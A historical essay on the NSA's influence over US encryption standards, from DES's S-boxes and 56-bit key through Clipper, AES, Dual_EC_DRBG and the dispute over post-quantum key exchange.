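NBS needed clearance before it could publish the cipher. The NSA gave its approval in January 1975 and the Justice Department in February. On 17 March NBS printed the whole cipher in the *Federal Register* and invited comments, and in August it published the proposed standard. At NBS's request, IBM agreed to let anyone build equipment for the standard without paying royalties on its patents.

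Publishing the cipher gave outsiders far more information than they had about earlier commercial ciphers, many of which the sellers kept secret. Anyone could now build it, test it and try to break it. But neither IBM nor the government explained some of its main design choices or the tests it had passed.

NBS received 29 responses: 18 from industry, 10 from federal agencies and one from Congress. Most of the objections were practical. According to NBS's summary, reprinted by the Office of Technology Assessment, eleven responses warned that the cipher could seriously degrade some communication systems. Ten feared that it would put manufacturers at a disadvantage if their equipment did not handle data in the 64-bit blocks that DES uses. Eight thought the cipher was not secure enough. NBS made minor changes to the text of the standard but did not change the cipher. Davis said that some people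 had asked for something simpler and others for something stronger, and that no standard could satisfy them all.

Hellman wrote in October 1975 that he and Diffie were worried that the cipher, though probably safe from companies, might be "extremely vulnerable to attack by an intelligence organization". Late that year Jack Brooks, the Texas congressman for whom the Brooks Act is named, asked whether the NSA had unduly influenced NBS in setting the level of security. NBS responded to the technical criticism by organizing two workshops and inviting its critics to both.

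### The workshops of 1976

The first workshop took place on 30 and 31 August 1976 and dealt with brute-force attacks. NBS presented it as a study of how quickly computer hardware would improve, with a machine for finding DES keys as the test case. Meissner (1976) records in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* that the participants concluded that no machine able to find a key in about a day could exist before 1990.

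Diffie objected to the way NBS had framed the discussion. He suggested that the organizers' interests might differ from those of the participants, and wanted to consider what would make a good standard. Representatives of Collins Radio, which was already developing DES equipment, warned that making the cipher more complex might mean it would not fit on a single chip for another two years.

NBS held the second workshop, on the mathematics of the cipher, on 21 and 22 September 1976, according to the NBS report by Branstad and his colleagues. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence staff mistakenly dated it to September 1977, probably because NBS published the report that month. The Office of Technology Assessment repeated the 1977 date in its text, although its chronology gives September 1976. The year matters because the Commerce Department approved DES in November 1976, so a workshop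 in September 1977 would have come ten months too late to affect the decision.

Forty-two people attended, including Hellman, Diffie, the cryptography historian David Kahn and an NBC television reporter. Nobody from the NSA is on the list of participants, so Tuchman had to do most of the explaining about what the agency had asked for.

Much of the argument concerned the S-boxes, eight tables inside DES that replace each group of six bits with a group of four. The cipher's resistance to mathematical attack depends heavily on them. Neil Sloane of Bell Labs said that they did not look random. Tuchman agreed, and said that IBM had selected them to make the cipher stronger. When John Scantlin of the Lexar Corporation asked how, Tuchman replied that IBM had sought permission to export the cipher and discovered that it had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles". The NSA had asked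 IBM not to reveal those principles or the details of the attacks it had tried on its own cipher.

IBM gave the Senate staff a slightly different explanation, that sensitive information had emerged while the NSA was testing the cipher. This leaves unclear whether IBM found the principles independently, as Tuchman maintained, or learned some of them from the agency. Either way, IBM had a commercial reason to keep them secret, because it needed an export licence.

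Several workshop participants asked whether a public standard could rest on secret criteria. NBS answered that the government always classified the design criteria for its own ciphers. It considered a standard acceptable if it was useful, precise enough for manufacturers to follow and equally open to competitors. This answer was reasonable for companies that wanted to build DES chips, but it did not help those deciding whether to trust them. Scantlin, whose firm wanted to protect large transfers of money, said his firm knew how the cipher worked but not why. He worried that the S-boxes might hide a trap door, a deliberate weakness that only its makers could exploit. Julian Bigelow of the Institute for Advanced Study, who chaired the workshop, called the idea foolish.

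Robert Morris of Bell Labs partly agreed with both sides. He expected well-designed S-boxes to be better than random ones and thought the cipher was probably the best anyone could devise under the circumstances, but he was "shocked" that IBM and the government would not discuss the design.

The participants looked for a mathematical shortcut but found none. Their consensus was that the government should adopt DES at once and that someone should keep testing it, though nobody suggested who should do the work or pay for it. Walter Sedelow of the NSF asked for the record to show that some members had vigorously opposed the key length. Even Hellman accepted that DES was probably the best standard the government could issue at the time, but he wanted the secret material declassified. He also advised NBS to consult others besides the NSA next time. NIST eventually chose DES's successor through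 an open contest.

Two days of fruitless searching was weak evidence that the cipher was sound, especially when so few people outside the NSA had experience breaking ciphers. IBM had much stronger evidence, since Tuchman said its staff had spent 17 man-years analyzing the cipher without finding a shortcut. But outsiders could not judge the quality of that work while the attacks remained secret.

Lexar had written its own evaluation of DES, and NBS forwarded it for comment to the NSA, which had helped with the cipher. NBS had done the same with earlier criticism. The NSA's reply arrived in June 1977, five months after NBS had published the standard. The agency confirmed that several of the patterns Lexar had found in the S-boxes were design criteria, so Lexar had recovered part of the secret by studying the tables. The NSA responded to many of Lexar's other observations only by saying that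 nobody had discovered a security weakness.

### Adoption and spread

According to Smid and Branstad, the decision to keep the cipher unchanged was made immediately after the workshop. They recall that users and vendors thought the key was adequate for 10 to 15 years, and that some people feared changing its length would make the equipment impossible to export. The Secretary of Commerce approved DES on 23 November 1976. NBS published it on 15 January 1977, and federal agencies had to comply from 15 July. NBS promised to review the standard every five years.

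According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the NSA had spent an estimated $460,000 on DES by the end of 1977, compared with $515,000 for NBS and between $6 million and $10 million for IBM.

Fairly few people were required to use DES. Federal agencies had to use it only if they had decided that some of their unclassified data needed encryption, and the head of an agency could waive even that requirement after consulting NBS. Private companies could ignore DES, as they could other NBS standards.

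Government purchasing nevertheless created a market for DES products. NBS tested devices to confirm they carried out the cipher correctly, and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, issued the procurement rules. A manufacturer that wanted federal customers had to pass the tests, and could then sell the same device to anyone in the country. By 1988 NBS had validated 31 versions, and buyers could get DES hardware for less than $100. Smid and Branstad believed that private companies chose the cipher because the government's endorsement implied an approved degree of security. This is plausible, because few buyers could judge a cipher for themselves.

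Banks became the most important users outside government. Howard Crumb of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told the 1977 conference that Fedwire, the network banks used to transfer money through the Federal Reserve, carried more than $100 billion a day. The Federal Reserve had asked companies in January 1975 how to make the network more secure. NBS published IBM's cipher two months later, and several of the companies that replied recommended it. The NSA also recommended DES to the Federal Reserve Board.

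Other organizations then recommended or required the cipher. The American Bankers Association recommended it for sensitive financial data, and the American National Standards Institute, which publishes voluntary standards for US industry, adopted it in 1981. Banks used it to protect the PINs that customers typed into cash machines. In 1984 the Treasury ordered its departments to authenticate their electronic payments and certified only equipment that used DES. By then a bank that preferred another cipher would have had trouble exchanging messages with other banks and with the government.

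DES had less success as a formal international standard. The International Organization for Standardization voted to approve it in 1986, but then decided not to standardize any cipher and never published the document.

The NSA had helped to establish DES but could not persuade the standard's main users, the banks, to give it up. In the mid-1980s the agency offered a new set of ciphers, which it would design and keep secret inside sealed chips. The plan also included a way for the agency to keep copies of the keys, according to American Banker's *In Encryption Politics, Some Good News for Bankers*. Johnson explains that the banks had invested a good deal of money in DES and asked the agency to leave it alone.

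### The Senate inquiry and the NSA's two roles

The Senate staff who investigated the Meyer letter also examined claims that the NSA had secretly weakened DES. They found that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had "indirectly assisted" in developing the S-boxes. But they concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design and IBM had "made all pertinent decisions regarding it". They reported that most of the scientists they consulted considered DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

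The staff had read more than 200 pages of documents, but the full study was classified, so outsiders could not check these findings or the one about Meyer. Johnson later wrote that the NSA "unquestionably exercised an influential role in the algorithm". Both descriptions can be true if IBM was free to refuse the NSA's advice. But refusing would have been risky, because the NSA was going to evaluate IBM's entry for NBS.

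Hellman's main objection was that the NSA had a conflict of interest, even if no one had tampered with the algorithm. The NSA advised NBS on security, but it also eavesdropped on communications, and a strong public cipher could make eavesdropping harder. He told the second workshop that the agency therefore had "a vested interest in imposing a weak algorithm". Seymour Jeffery of NBS replied that it was wrong to assume impropriety without evidence. But the best evidence either way was in the design criteria and test results that IBM was withholding at the NSA's request.

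The NSA also had reasons to want a sound cipher. Foreign governments, like the NSA, could exploit a weakness in DES, and American banks would be among the victims. The NSA would have been reckless to recommend the cipher to the Federal Reserve while believing that the Soviet Union could easily break it.

Johnson's history shows that the NSA's conflict of interest was real, whatever its effect on the cipher. After the NSA agreed to help NBS, its officials debated how to go about "minimizing the damage". They considered the prospect that a single standard might drive out rival ciphers. They also had to consider how strong the standard should be, and they compromised on a 56-bit key.

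## What changed in the cipher: the S-boxes and the key length

Outsiders suspected that the NSA had weakened DES in two places, the S-boxes and the key. Later evidence supports only the suspicion about the key. IBM, with some help from the NSA, made the S-boxes unusually resistant to a mathematical attack that academics had not yet discovered. But the NSA also pressed IBM to shorten the key, which made it easier for an attacker to try every possible key.

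### What the S-boxes do

DES encrypts a message in blocks of 64 bits. It splits each block into two 32-bit halves and repeats the same operation for sixteen rounds. In each round, the cipher stretches one half to 48 bits by copying some of its bits, then combines it with 48 bits of the key, giving a 1 where two bits differ and a 0 where they match. The S-boxes then replace each group of six bits with four. Finally, the cipher shuffles the resulting 32 bits, combines them with the other half of the block and swaps the halves.

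Every step except the S-boxes is linear, meaning that each output bit is a sum of input bits in which 1 + 1 counts as 0. If the S-boxes were linear too, an attacker who had a message and its encrypted form could write simultaneous equations for the bits of the key and solve them. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that such a cipher would be trivial to break. Don Coppersmith was an IBM mathematician who had helped design the S-boxes.

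### Who changed the S-boxes

Because so much depended on the S-boxes, they were an obvious place to hide a weakness. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, recalled that the numbers in them had no apparent purpose and that some people feared the NSA had embedded a trap door. Branstad and colleagues reported that one participant in the second NBS workshop had found no weakness in the structure of the S-boxes but thought it might resemble a structure that could conceal one.

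Alan Konheim, a member of IBM's design team, gave the suspicion its best-known support when he said that IBM had sent the S-boxes "off to Washington" and that they "came back and were all different". His colleague Walter Tuchman told the workshop that the published cipher was exactly what IBM had submitted. Both statements can be true if the NSA changed the S-boxes before IBM submitted the cipher. But an encyclopedia article in SolarSPELL, a digital library at Arizona State University, also quotes Tuchman as saying that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire", which is harder to reconcile with Konheim's account.

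In a mailing-list message, *IBM's original S-Boxes for DES?*, Hughes (2004) reported a more specific account from an interview with Tuchman. Tuchman said that the S-boxes had to meet a set of mathematical requirements, and that the NSA did not help choose the final tables once those requirements were set. His account leaves open whether the NSA helped write the requirements. It would also fit the Senate staff's finding that the agency "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes but did not tamper with the design.

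In February 2011 Dickie George, the technical director of the NSA directorate that protects US information, told a security conference that "we had to change the S-boxes" so that they could withstand practical attacks. George had served on one of the teams that evaluated DES in the 1970s. He denied that the agency had added a backdoor, and doubted that its staff had been good enough to hide one from outside experts. According to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret*, George had spent a year reconstructing the story from documents of the time, and the teams' notes were not always consistent.

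George's account supports Konheim's memory that the tables changed, but Konheim's remark doesn't show whether the new ones were better or worse. George had an interest in defending his agency. Better evidence came from two academics in Israel who had no part in designing DES.

### Differential cryptanalysis

In July 1990, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) described a new way to attack ciphers, which Eli Biham had developed with Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA. In general terms, the attacker gets the target to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results. If certain differences appear more often than they would by chance, they reveal something about the key.

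Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their method was faster than trying every key for versions with up to fifteen rounds, but the real cipher has sixteen. They later extended the attack to all sixteen rounds, which required about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages.

That number is about 450 times smaller than the number of DES keys, but the attack is harder than this makes it look. An attacker can test keys on his own equipment, but he needs a device that holds the secret key to encrypt the chosen messages. At a million blocks a second, that device would need about five years to encrypt them all, which is why Coppersmith considered the attack infeasible.

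He also revealed that the IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, sixteen years before Biham and Shamir's paper, and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. One of IBM's rules was that changing one input bit of an S-box must change at least two output bits, so that a small difference between two messages would spread to more S-boxes in later rounds. Another rule gave an attacker at most a one-in-four chance of predicting how a difference would pass through an S-box. The attacker must predict correctly at every S-box the difference reaches, so these probabilities multiply, and with ten S-boxes the chance of success is below one in a million.

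Randomly chosen S-boxes would have resisted the attack much less well. Neil Sloane had recommended them at the workshop because he distrusted the regularities in IBM's S-boxes. His colleague Robert Morris had correctly expected carefully designed S-boxes to be stronger.

Coppersmith said the design rules were kept secret because they would have revealed the attack. The attack worked against many ciphers, and after discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the rules private to preserve the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. Coppersmith was not a neutral witness, since he was one of the designers and wanted to dispel the rumours of a trap door. But readers could check his rules against the published tables, and outsiders had already worked out several of the rules.

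The S-boxes' resistance to Biham and Shamir's attack does not rule out another kind of trap door. They were less resistant to linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed shortly before Coppersmith wrote. Matsui's attack needs less data than Biham and Shamir's, and the attacker does not have to choose the messages. Coppersmith recalled that IBM had not used a rule that would have given stronger protection against it. Steven Bellovin, a security researcher, wrote that the designers did not know about this attack. The weaker protection looks more like a limit of their knowledge than a deliberate choice, especially since Coppersmith judged even this attack much harder than trying every key.

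### How the key came to have 56 bits

Censors blacked out part of the passage about the key in one release of Johnson's history of the NSA, but the SolarSPELL article quotes a fuller version. According to that version, the NSA worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher "against all except brute force attacks", but also tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56 bits.

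A DES key still takes up 64 bits, but eight of them only detect errors, so 56 bits determine the number of possible keys. Johnson's account shows that this length was partly negotiated, as the Senate staff had already found, although the format could make it look like a simple engineering choice. Hellman had told the second workshop that the NSA set the key size. He was right about the agency's influence but overstated its control, since IBM did not accept 48 bits.

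The negotiation is hard to reconcile with George's statement that the NSA saw no need to change anything besides the S-boxes. Johnson is more believable on this point because he was writing from the agency's files for readers with top-secret clearances, and had little reason to invent a request that would embarrass the agency.

A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. A 64-bit key has 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is 2⁸, or 256, times as many. Suppose that a machine can test 10¹² keys a second. It would try every 56-bit key in about 20 hours:

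7.2 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹² = 72,000 seconds

The same machine would need about seven months to try every possible 64-bit key, but less than five minutes to try every 48-bit key. On average, it would find the right key halfway through the search.

The experts at the second workshop concluded that 48 bits, the length the NSA had wanted, was too short for most uses. They thought 56 bits was adequate for business at the time, though a longer key would be safer. John Scantlin of Lexar warned that if careless users typed ordinary printable characters as a key, an attacker would have only about as many possibilities to try as with a 48-bit key.

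Diffie and Hellman wanted a key of 128 to 256 bits. Diffie argued at the first workshop that this would not complicate the equipment much, because only about a fifth of the circuits needed for DES depended on the key. Durrell Hillis of Motorola shared Collins Radio's view that a longer key might delay production, which was a serious objection for a government that wanted equipment soon. But this objection applied only to keys longer than 56 bits, so it did not explain why the NSA had wanted a shorter one.

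### What a search would cost

NBS calculated that one of its own devices, which needed eight microseconds to encrypt a block, would take about 17,000 years to try every key. The figure was a poor guide to security, because attackers can divide the keys among as many devices as they can afford, and the devices hardly need to communicate with each other. Dennis Branstad of NBS explained this at the first workshop. A million devices like the bureau's would have needed about six days.

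Diffie and Hellman proposed a machine with a million specially made chips, each testing one key every microsecond. The machine would test 10¹² keys a second and find the right one in ten hours on average. They estimated that it would cost $20 million, or about $5,000 per key found if it ran continuously for about four and a half years. They expected the cost per key to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years.

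Diffie (1998), in the foreword to *Cracking DES*, recalled first thinking that a machine to crack DES would cost $650 million and take a week. Hellman then took up the problem, and together they brought the estimate down to $20 million and a day.

Engineers at the first workshop doubted that a cheap chip could work so fast. One objection was that the chip would need 40 microseconds per key, which would lengthen the full search from 20 hours to 33 days. Hillis said a million chips would not be an unusually large order, but they would probably cost closer to $100 each than $10. The chips alone would then cost about $100 million.

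The workshop's designs, which Meissner tabulated, ranged from $4 million for a machine that would take nine years to $72 million for one that would take about a day. The engineers gave the $72 million machine only a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. At the second workshop, Tuchman put the cost of a one-day machine at around $200 million and predicted that nobody would build it. Hellman pointed out that IBM's specialists had earlier given much lower estimates than the first workshop had. Konheim answered that IBM had forgotten to include development costs.

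The highest and lowest estimates for a machine that could find a key in a day differed by a factor of ten. Even the highest, $200 million, was not clearly beyond the budget of a major intelligence agency, though it would have deterred almost any thief. NBS and its supporters judged the key by whether it could protect commercial data such as money transfers. Diffie was more worried about the NSA, which he said could have such a machine built through its existing channels. Because the two sides had different attackers in mind, better cost estimates alone could not have settled their dispute.

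### The machine of 1998

Faster chips gradually made the search more practical. In 1993 Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research, a Canadian telecommunications laboratory, designed a $1 million machine that could find a key in an average of 3.5 hours. He relied on mature technology so that his estimate would not depend on guesses about future chips (Wiener 1994, *Efficient DES Key Search*). Diffie noted Wiener's remark that a director at the company could have hidden the machine's cost in his budget.

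The first public searches used ordinary computers. In 1997 the security company RSA offered a prize for finding a DES key, and volunteers who linked their computers over the internet won it in five months. They won again in early 1998, after 39 days. These contests showed that a search was possible, but Diffie explained that a spy could not search this way, because thousands of strangers would know about it.

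US officials still described DES as expensive to break. One figure they gave was 78,000 computers working for 96 days, according to the first chapter of *Cracking DES*, a book hosted on the computer security website Packet Storm. The book's publisher, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy and free speech online, built a machine to prove the officials wrong. Building it took less than a year and cost under $250,000.

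The EFF machine connected an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips. In July 1998 it found the key for another RSA contest in 56 hours. EFF reported a speed of more than 88 billion keys a second. Rambus, a chip company that later bought one of the firms behind the design, reports more than 92 billion, from over 37,000 search units working at once. At either speed, trying every key would have taken about nine days, so EFF was lucky to find the right one after searching roughly a quarter of them. The following January, the machine and a worldwide team of volunteers together tested more than 240 billion keys a second and found a key in just under 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

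The estimates and the finished machine compare as follows:

| Machine | Cost | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| One NBS device, 1976 | Existing equipment | 17,000 years |
| Cheapest workshop design, 1976 | $4 million | 9 years |
| Workshop design with 200 fast processors, 1976 | $13.5 million | 3 months |
| Workshop design with a million chips, 1976 | $72 million | 20 hours |
| Diffie and Hellman's design, 1976 | $20 million | 20 hours |
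| Wiener's design, 1993 | $1 million | 7 hours |
| EFF's machine, 1998 | Under $250,000 | 9 days |

EFF's machine confirmed Diffie and Hellman's main claim, that an organization with enough money could search all the keys with simple, specialized hardware. It did not confirm their forecast of how fast the cost would fall. Over four and a half years of use, the machine would have found keys for about $700 each, well above the $50 they had expected by 1986. The engineers of 1976 were also right that the chips would take time to develop. But a small nonprofit's success in 1998 shows only that such a machine was possible by then, and a wealthy government could have secretly built one much earlier.

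### Who gained from the design

The NSA gained the most from this combination of strong S-boxes and a short key. The S-boxes protected American data from opponents who had clever mathematicians but little money. Keeping the design rules secret also preserved a method of attack that the NSA could use against foreign ciphers. The short key left DES vulnerable to organizations that could afford an enormous search through the possible keys, and the NSA was likely to be among the first. However, Diffie and Hellman offered no proof that the agency had built a search machine, and its wish for a shorter key does not show that it ever read DES-encrypted messages.

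NBS gained a standard that manufacturers could fit on a single chip and that outlasted the five to ten years mentioned in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report. George said the NSA's evaluators had not expected DES to last so long, so they had made no provision for lengthening the key. NBS also had to defend a key length that the NSA had negotiated with IBM, and to answer suspicions about the S-boxes without being able to publish the evidence that would have helped dispel them.

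The NSA's advantage was also hard to keep. Unlike a trap door, a short key helps every attacker who can pay for the search, including foreign governments, and the price falls as chips improve. Old messages become vulnerable too if someone kept copies. By December 1997, DES was in 466 American encryption products and 281 foreign ones, according to a company survey that EFF cited. Diffie predicted that people would keep using it because they had invested so much in the equipment. Years later, RFC Editor's *Security Implications of Using the Data Encryption Standard (DES)*, a technical document for internet engineers, still warned that relying on DES was "a serious error", but acknowledged that replacing it everywhere at once would be very costly.

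## Later encryption standards, from the Clipper chip to post-quantum ciphers

The NSA helped shape several more encryption standards after DES. Its influence lasted longer when few outsiders were watching, as with a random-number generator that NIST approved in 2006. By contrast, the government failed to persuade people to buy telephones that openly gave the police a way to listen. In both cases the NSA had to work through NIST, because Congress had decided in 1987 that a civilian agency should set standards for unclassified federal data.

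### The Computer Security Act and the 1989 agreement

In September 1984 President Reagan issued a directive that made the NSA's director responsible for approving security standards for government computer systems, including some with no classified information. Landau (2014) reports in *Under the Radar* that the NSA described its role as only advisory, while government contractors told Congress otherwise. The National Academies also trace the new law to the banks' dispute with the NSA over its plan to stop endorsing DES products after 1988.

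The Computer Security Act of 1987 made NIST responsible for standards protecting sensitive but unclassified federal data. NIST was to draw on the NSA's technical advice "where appropriate", and the two agencies worked out what that meant in a March 1989 memorandum. They created a working group with three members from each agency, and both agencies reviewed its work before releasing it. Members could refer disputes to the secretaries of commerce and defense, or to the president. NIST kept the legal responsibility, but the NSA could delay a standard without explaining itself in public. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that these private negotiations could delay or block a standard without the oversight the law required, though officials at both agencies disagreed.

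The group's first task was to choose a method for digital signatures, which let the recipient of a message check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. NIST wanted a public-key method that could also be used to exchange secret keys, and it favoured RSA. The NSA did not want RSA encryption to spread as a result of federal approval of RSA signatures. After 18 meetings in 13 months, Dennis Branstad, who had led the DES project, and a colleague wrote to NIST's director: "We're not getting anywhere; these issues aren't technical, they're policy."

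The NSA eventually supplied its own method, which could sign messages but not encrypt them. During the open comment period, outside researchers found that the proposed key was too short, and NIST allowed longer keys before it adopted the standard in 1994. Public comment could not reveal why NIST had given up RSA, which became clear only when Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an advocacy group, published the working group's minutes. The NSA kept RSA out of the federal signature standard until 1998, though it could not stop companies from using it.

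### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone device that would encrypt calls with DES. Officials feared that a mass market for such devices would defeat court-approved wiretaps, and on 16 April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative called the Clipper chip. The NSA had designed the chip and its cipher, Skipjack. Skipjack's 80-bit key had about 17 million times as many possible values as a DES key, so the chip protected calls much better than DES did against everyone except the government.

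Each chip had its own built-in key. The government would split a copy of that key in two and give the halves to separate agencies, an arrangement called key escrow. During a call, the chip transmitted the call's key in a form that only someone with the chip's key could read. Police with a court order could collect both halves, recover the call's key and listen.

The government was open about this access but kept Skipjack classified. It let five outside experts examine the cipher, one of whom was Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES. They reported in July 1993 that they saw no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but other researchers could not repeat their tests because the cipher was secret. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories, who had been given a device to test, showed that users could defeat the escrow and still use the encryption.

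NIST's request for comments drew 320 replies, almost all hostile. Even the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission objected. NIST's own advisory board was concerned about the cost and about how companies would sell the products abroad, where buyers had little reason to want a telephone whose keys were held by the US government. NIST adopted the voluntary standard anyway in February 1994. Landau describes NIST as a "laundering" mechanism for the NSA's project.

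The FBI bought 9,000 Clipper telephones to start the market. Other buyers, mostly in Venezuela and the Middle East, bought fewer than 8,000. DES had spread because banks needed a common cipher and the government's approval reassured them. But the government's involvement in Clipper was the main reason to buy something else, and alternatives remained legal. The government had more success as a customer. In 1995 it specified Fortezza cards, which used Skipjack, in a Defense Department purchase of 750,000 units, according to the National Academies.

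Officials could also use export licences to make escrow more attractive. Under a 1992 agreement, software with 40-bit keys received quick export approval, although a personal computer could try every possible key in about a month. American companies did not want to sell a weaker version abroad than at home, so the export rule also weakened products in the United States. In 1995 officials proposed easier licensing for software with keys of up to 64 bits if it included escrow. The government substantially relaxed the export rules in 2000, after years of pressure from industry and Congress.

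### The contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard

NIST chose the successor to DES, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in nearly the opposite way. In January 1997 it announced that it wanted a new cipher and asked the public what the requirements should be. It discussed them at a workshop in April and published the final requirements in September. Each entry had to encrypt blocks of 128 bits and accept keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Designers had to explain their choices, analyze known attacks on their cipher and give up royalties if they won.

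By the deadline in June 1998, NIST had received 21 submissions, of which 15 were complete. The designers presented them at a conference in California that August, and anyone could attack them. Researchers broke one, Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA, during the meeting. Rival teams had the skill and motive to find faults in each other's work, whereas with DES the NSA had been the only evaluator with comparable expertise.

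After a second conference, in Rome, NIST reduced the candidates to five in August 1999. The finalists included entries from IBM, a team with Ronald Rivest and another with Eli Biham. At a third conference in April 2000, participants compared the finalists' security and speed on different kinds of equipment. On 2 October NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published a long report explaining why. It invited comments on a draft standard and issued the final version in November 2001.

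The NSA advised NIST but did not enter a cipher. It also measured how fast the finalists would run in hardware, and NIST published the measurements. The agency could still have favoured one finalist, but outsiders had by then spent nearly two years trying to break them all. In 2003 the government approved AES for classified information too, which gave the NSA a direct interest in its strength.

Even the shortest AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A machine that tested 10¹² keys a second, like the one Diffie and Hellman proposed against DES, would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. In 2011 researchers published a shortcut that reduced the work by a factor of about four, which made no practical difference.

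NIST chose Rijndael for its combination of security, speed and ease of use on small devices, although it judged that three of the other finalists had larger safety margins. NBS could not have run such a contest in 1973, when so few people outside the NSA studied ciphers. Most of the entrants, and most of the researchers who tried to break their ciphers, came from the open research that NSA officials had tried to restrain in the 1970s.

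### The random-number generator

In June 2006, NIST standardized four random-number generators without holding a contest. Encryption programs make keys from the unpredictable numbers such generators produce, so someone who can predict the numbers may not need to break the cipher. The NSA had supplied one of the four designs, Dual_EC_DRBG, and had promoted it in American and international standards bodies.

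At a cryptography conference in August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described a flaw in the generator. Whoever chose certain numbers built into it could have kept a secret that made its later output predictable. Shumow and Ferguson found the possible trap door from the published specification, but they could not tell from it whether anyone held the secret, and they did not accuse anyone of keeping it.

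John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, had already asked in 2004 where those numbers came from. A contractor working on the standard answered that the NSA had rejected generating new ones in a verifiable way and had told him not to discuss it publicly. NIST released this exchange only after the scandal. It kept the generator in the standard even after the 2007 talk, partly because users could in principle generate their own numbers, though few had a reason to.

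The generator was much slower than the other three, and few programmers chose it. A version in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a bug that stopped it from working, yet nobody reported it for years. But the security company RSA made the generator the default in one of its products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included this choice. RSA denied that it had knowingly adopted a flawed generator.

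In September 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about the agency's efforts to weaken commercial encryption. The *New York Times* reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST immediately advised people to stop using the algorithm, dropped it from a draft of the revised standard in April 2014 and issued the final version without it in 2015. Landau concludes that the algorithm was insecure, "at least against NSA's SIGINT group", the part of the agency that intercepts communications. Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, later called the agency's continued support for the algorithm after 2007 regrettable, but did not admit to a deliberate trap door.

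In theory only the holder of the secret can use a trap door of this kind, but in practice someone else can take it over. In December 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that intruders had altered the software in some of its firewalls. Researchers found that the changes, which dated from 2012, included a new value for one of the numbers in Dual_EC_DRBG. The new value could have let whoever chose it read traffic the firewalls were protecting.

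### NIST's outside review

NIST asked its advisory committee to examine how it made cryptographic standards, and the committee appointed seven experts, including Rivest. They reported in July 2014 that NIST had deferred too much to the NSA and had too few cryptographers of its own. They said NIST could still ask for the agency's advice, but needed enough expertise to judge it and reject it if necessary. They also favoured open competitions for important new algorithms and better records of how NIST reached its decisions.

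NIST published revised rules in March 2016. It committed itself to openness, technical merit and international acceptability, and to being clear about the NSA's contributions to its standards. It also affirmed that it, not the NSA, made the final decisions. NIST continued to work with the NSA because federal law still required it to consult the agency, and because it wanted the knowledge of the agency's many experts.

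These changes address the problem Kelsey faced in 2004 better than the Computer Security Act did. NIST had the legal authority to reject Dual_EC_DRBG, and Kelsey, a member of its staff, had asked the right question, but the agency accepted an evasive answer. A contest reduces the need to ask, because designers who cannot explain their numbers are likely to lose. Disclosure protects less, because NIST cannot publish what the NSA does not tell it.

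The new approach soon had a large test, when NIST invited post-quantum methods in 2016. These methods are designed to resist quantum computers, which use quantum physics to perform certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA and the elliptic-curve methods that protect most internet connections. NIST accepted 69 entries in 2017 and published its first three standards in August 2024. Researchers broke many of the entries during the process. In 2022 two mathematicians broke one of them, SIKE, with an attack that took about an hour on a single computer.

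The process was open but not completely transparent. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had worked on several entries, sued NIST in 2022 to obtain records of its dealings with the NSA.

### The dispute over post-quantum encryption

ML-KEM, one of the 2024 standards, lets two computers agree on a secret key. Its security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary body that writes the internet's technical specifications, had to decide whether to publish a way of using ML-KEM without an older method alongside it. The specification would apply to Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic.

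Most current post-quantum connections are hybrids. The two computers run both ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve method, then combine the results into one key, so an eavesdropper has to break both. A developer who writes as dig (2026) explains in *iroh, the NSA and PQC* that a hybrid is therefore at least as secure as the elliptic-curve method alone. A hybrid also sends little more data than ML-KEM alone. In the common hybrid, the elliptic-curve part adds 32 bytes to an opening message in which ML-KEM already takes up 1,184.

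Deirdre Connolly, a co-chair of the IETF's TLS group, proposed the specification for using ML-KEM alone in 2024. Bernstein opposed it from the start. His technical argument is that post-quantum methods are too new to trust on their own. Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) quotes his estimate that researchers have broken half of the proposals NIST received in 2017. Spies can record traffic now and decrypt it later, so a future break in ML-KEM would also expose old messages.

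Bernstein also accuses the NSA of using its money to create a market for weaker encryption. He cites Snowden's documents, which revealed an annual budget of about $250 million to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage" commercial products and standards. He argues that the agency did the same with 40-bit keys and Dual_EC_DRBG, while using stronger protection for its own data. Bernstein (2026), *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus*, charges that the NSA was trying to buy the IETF's endorsement.

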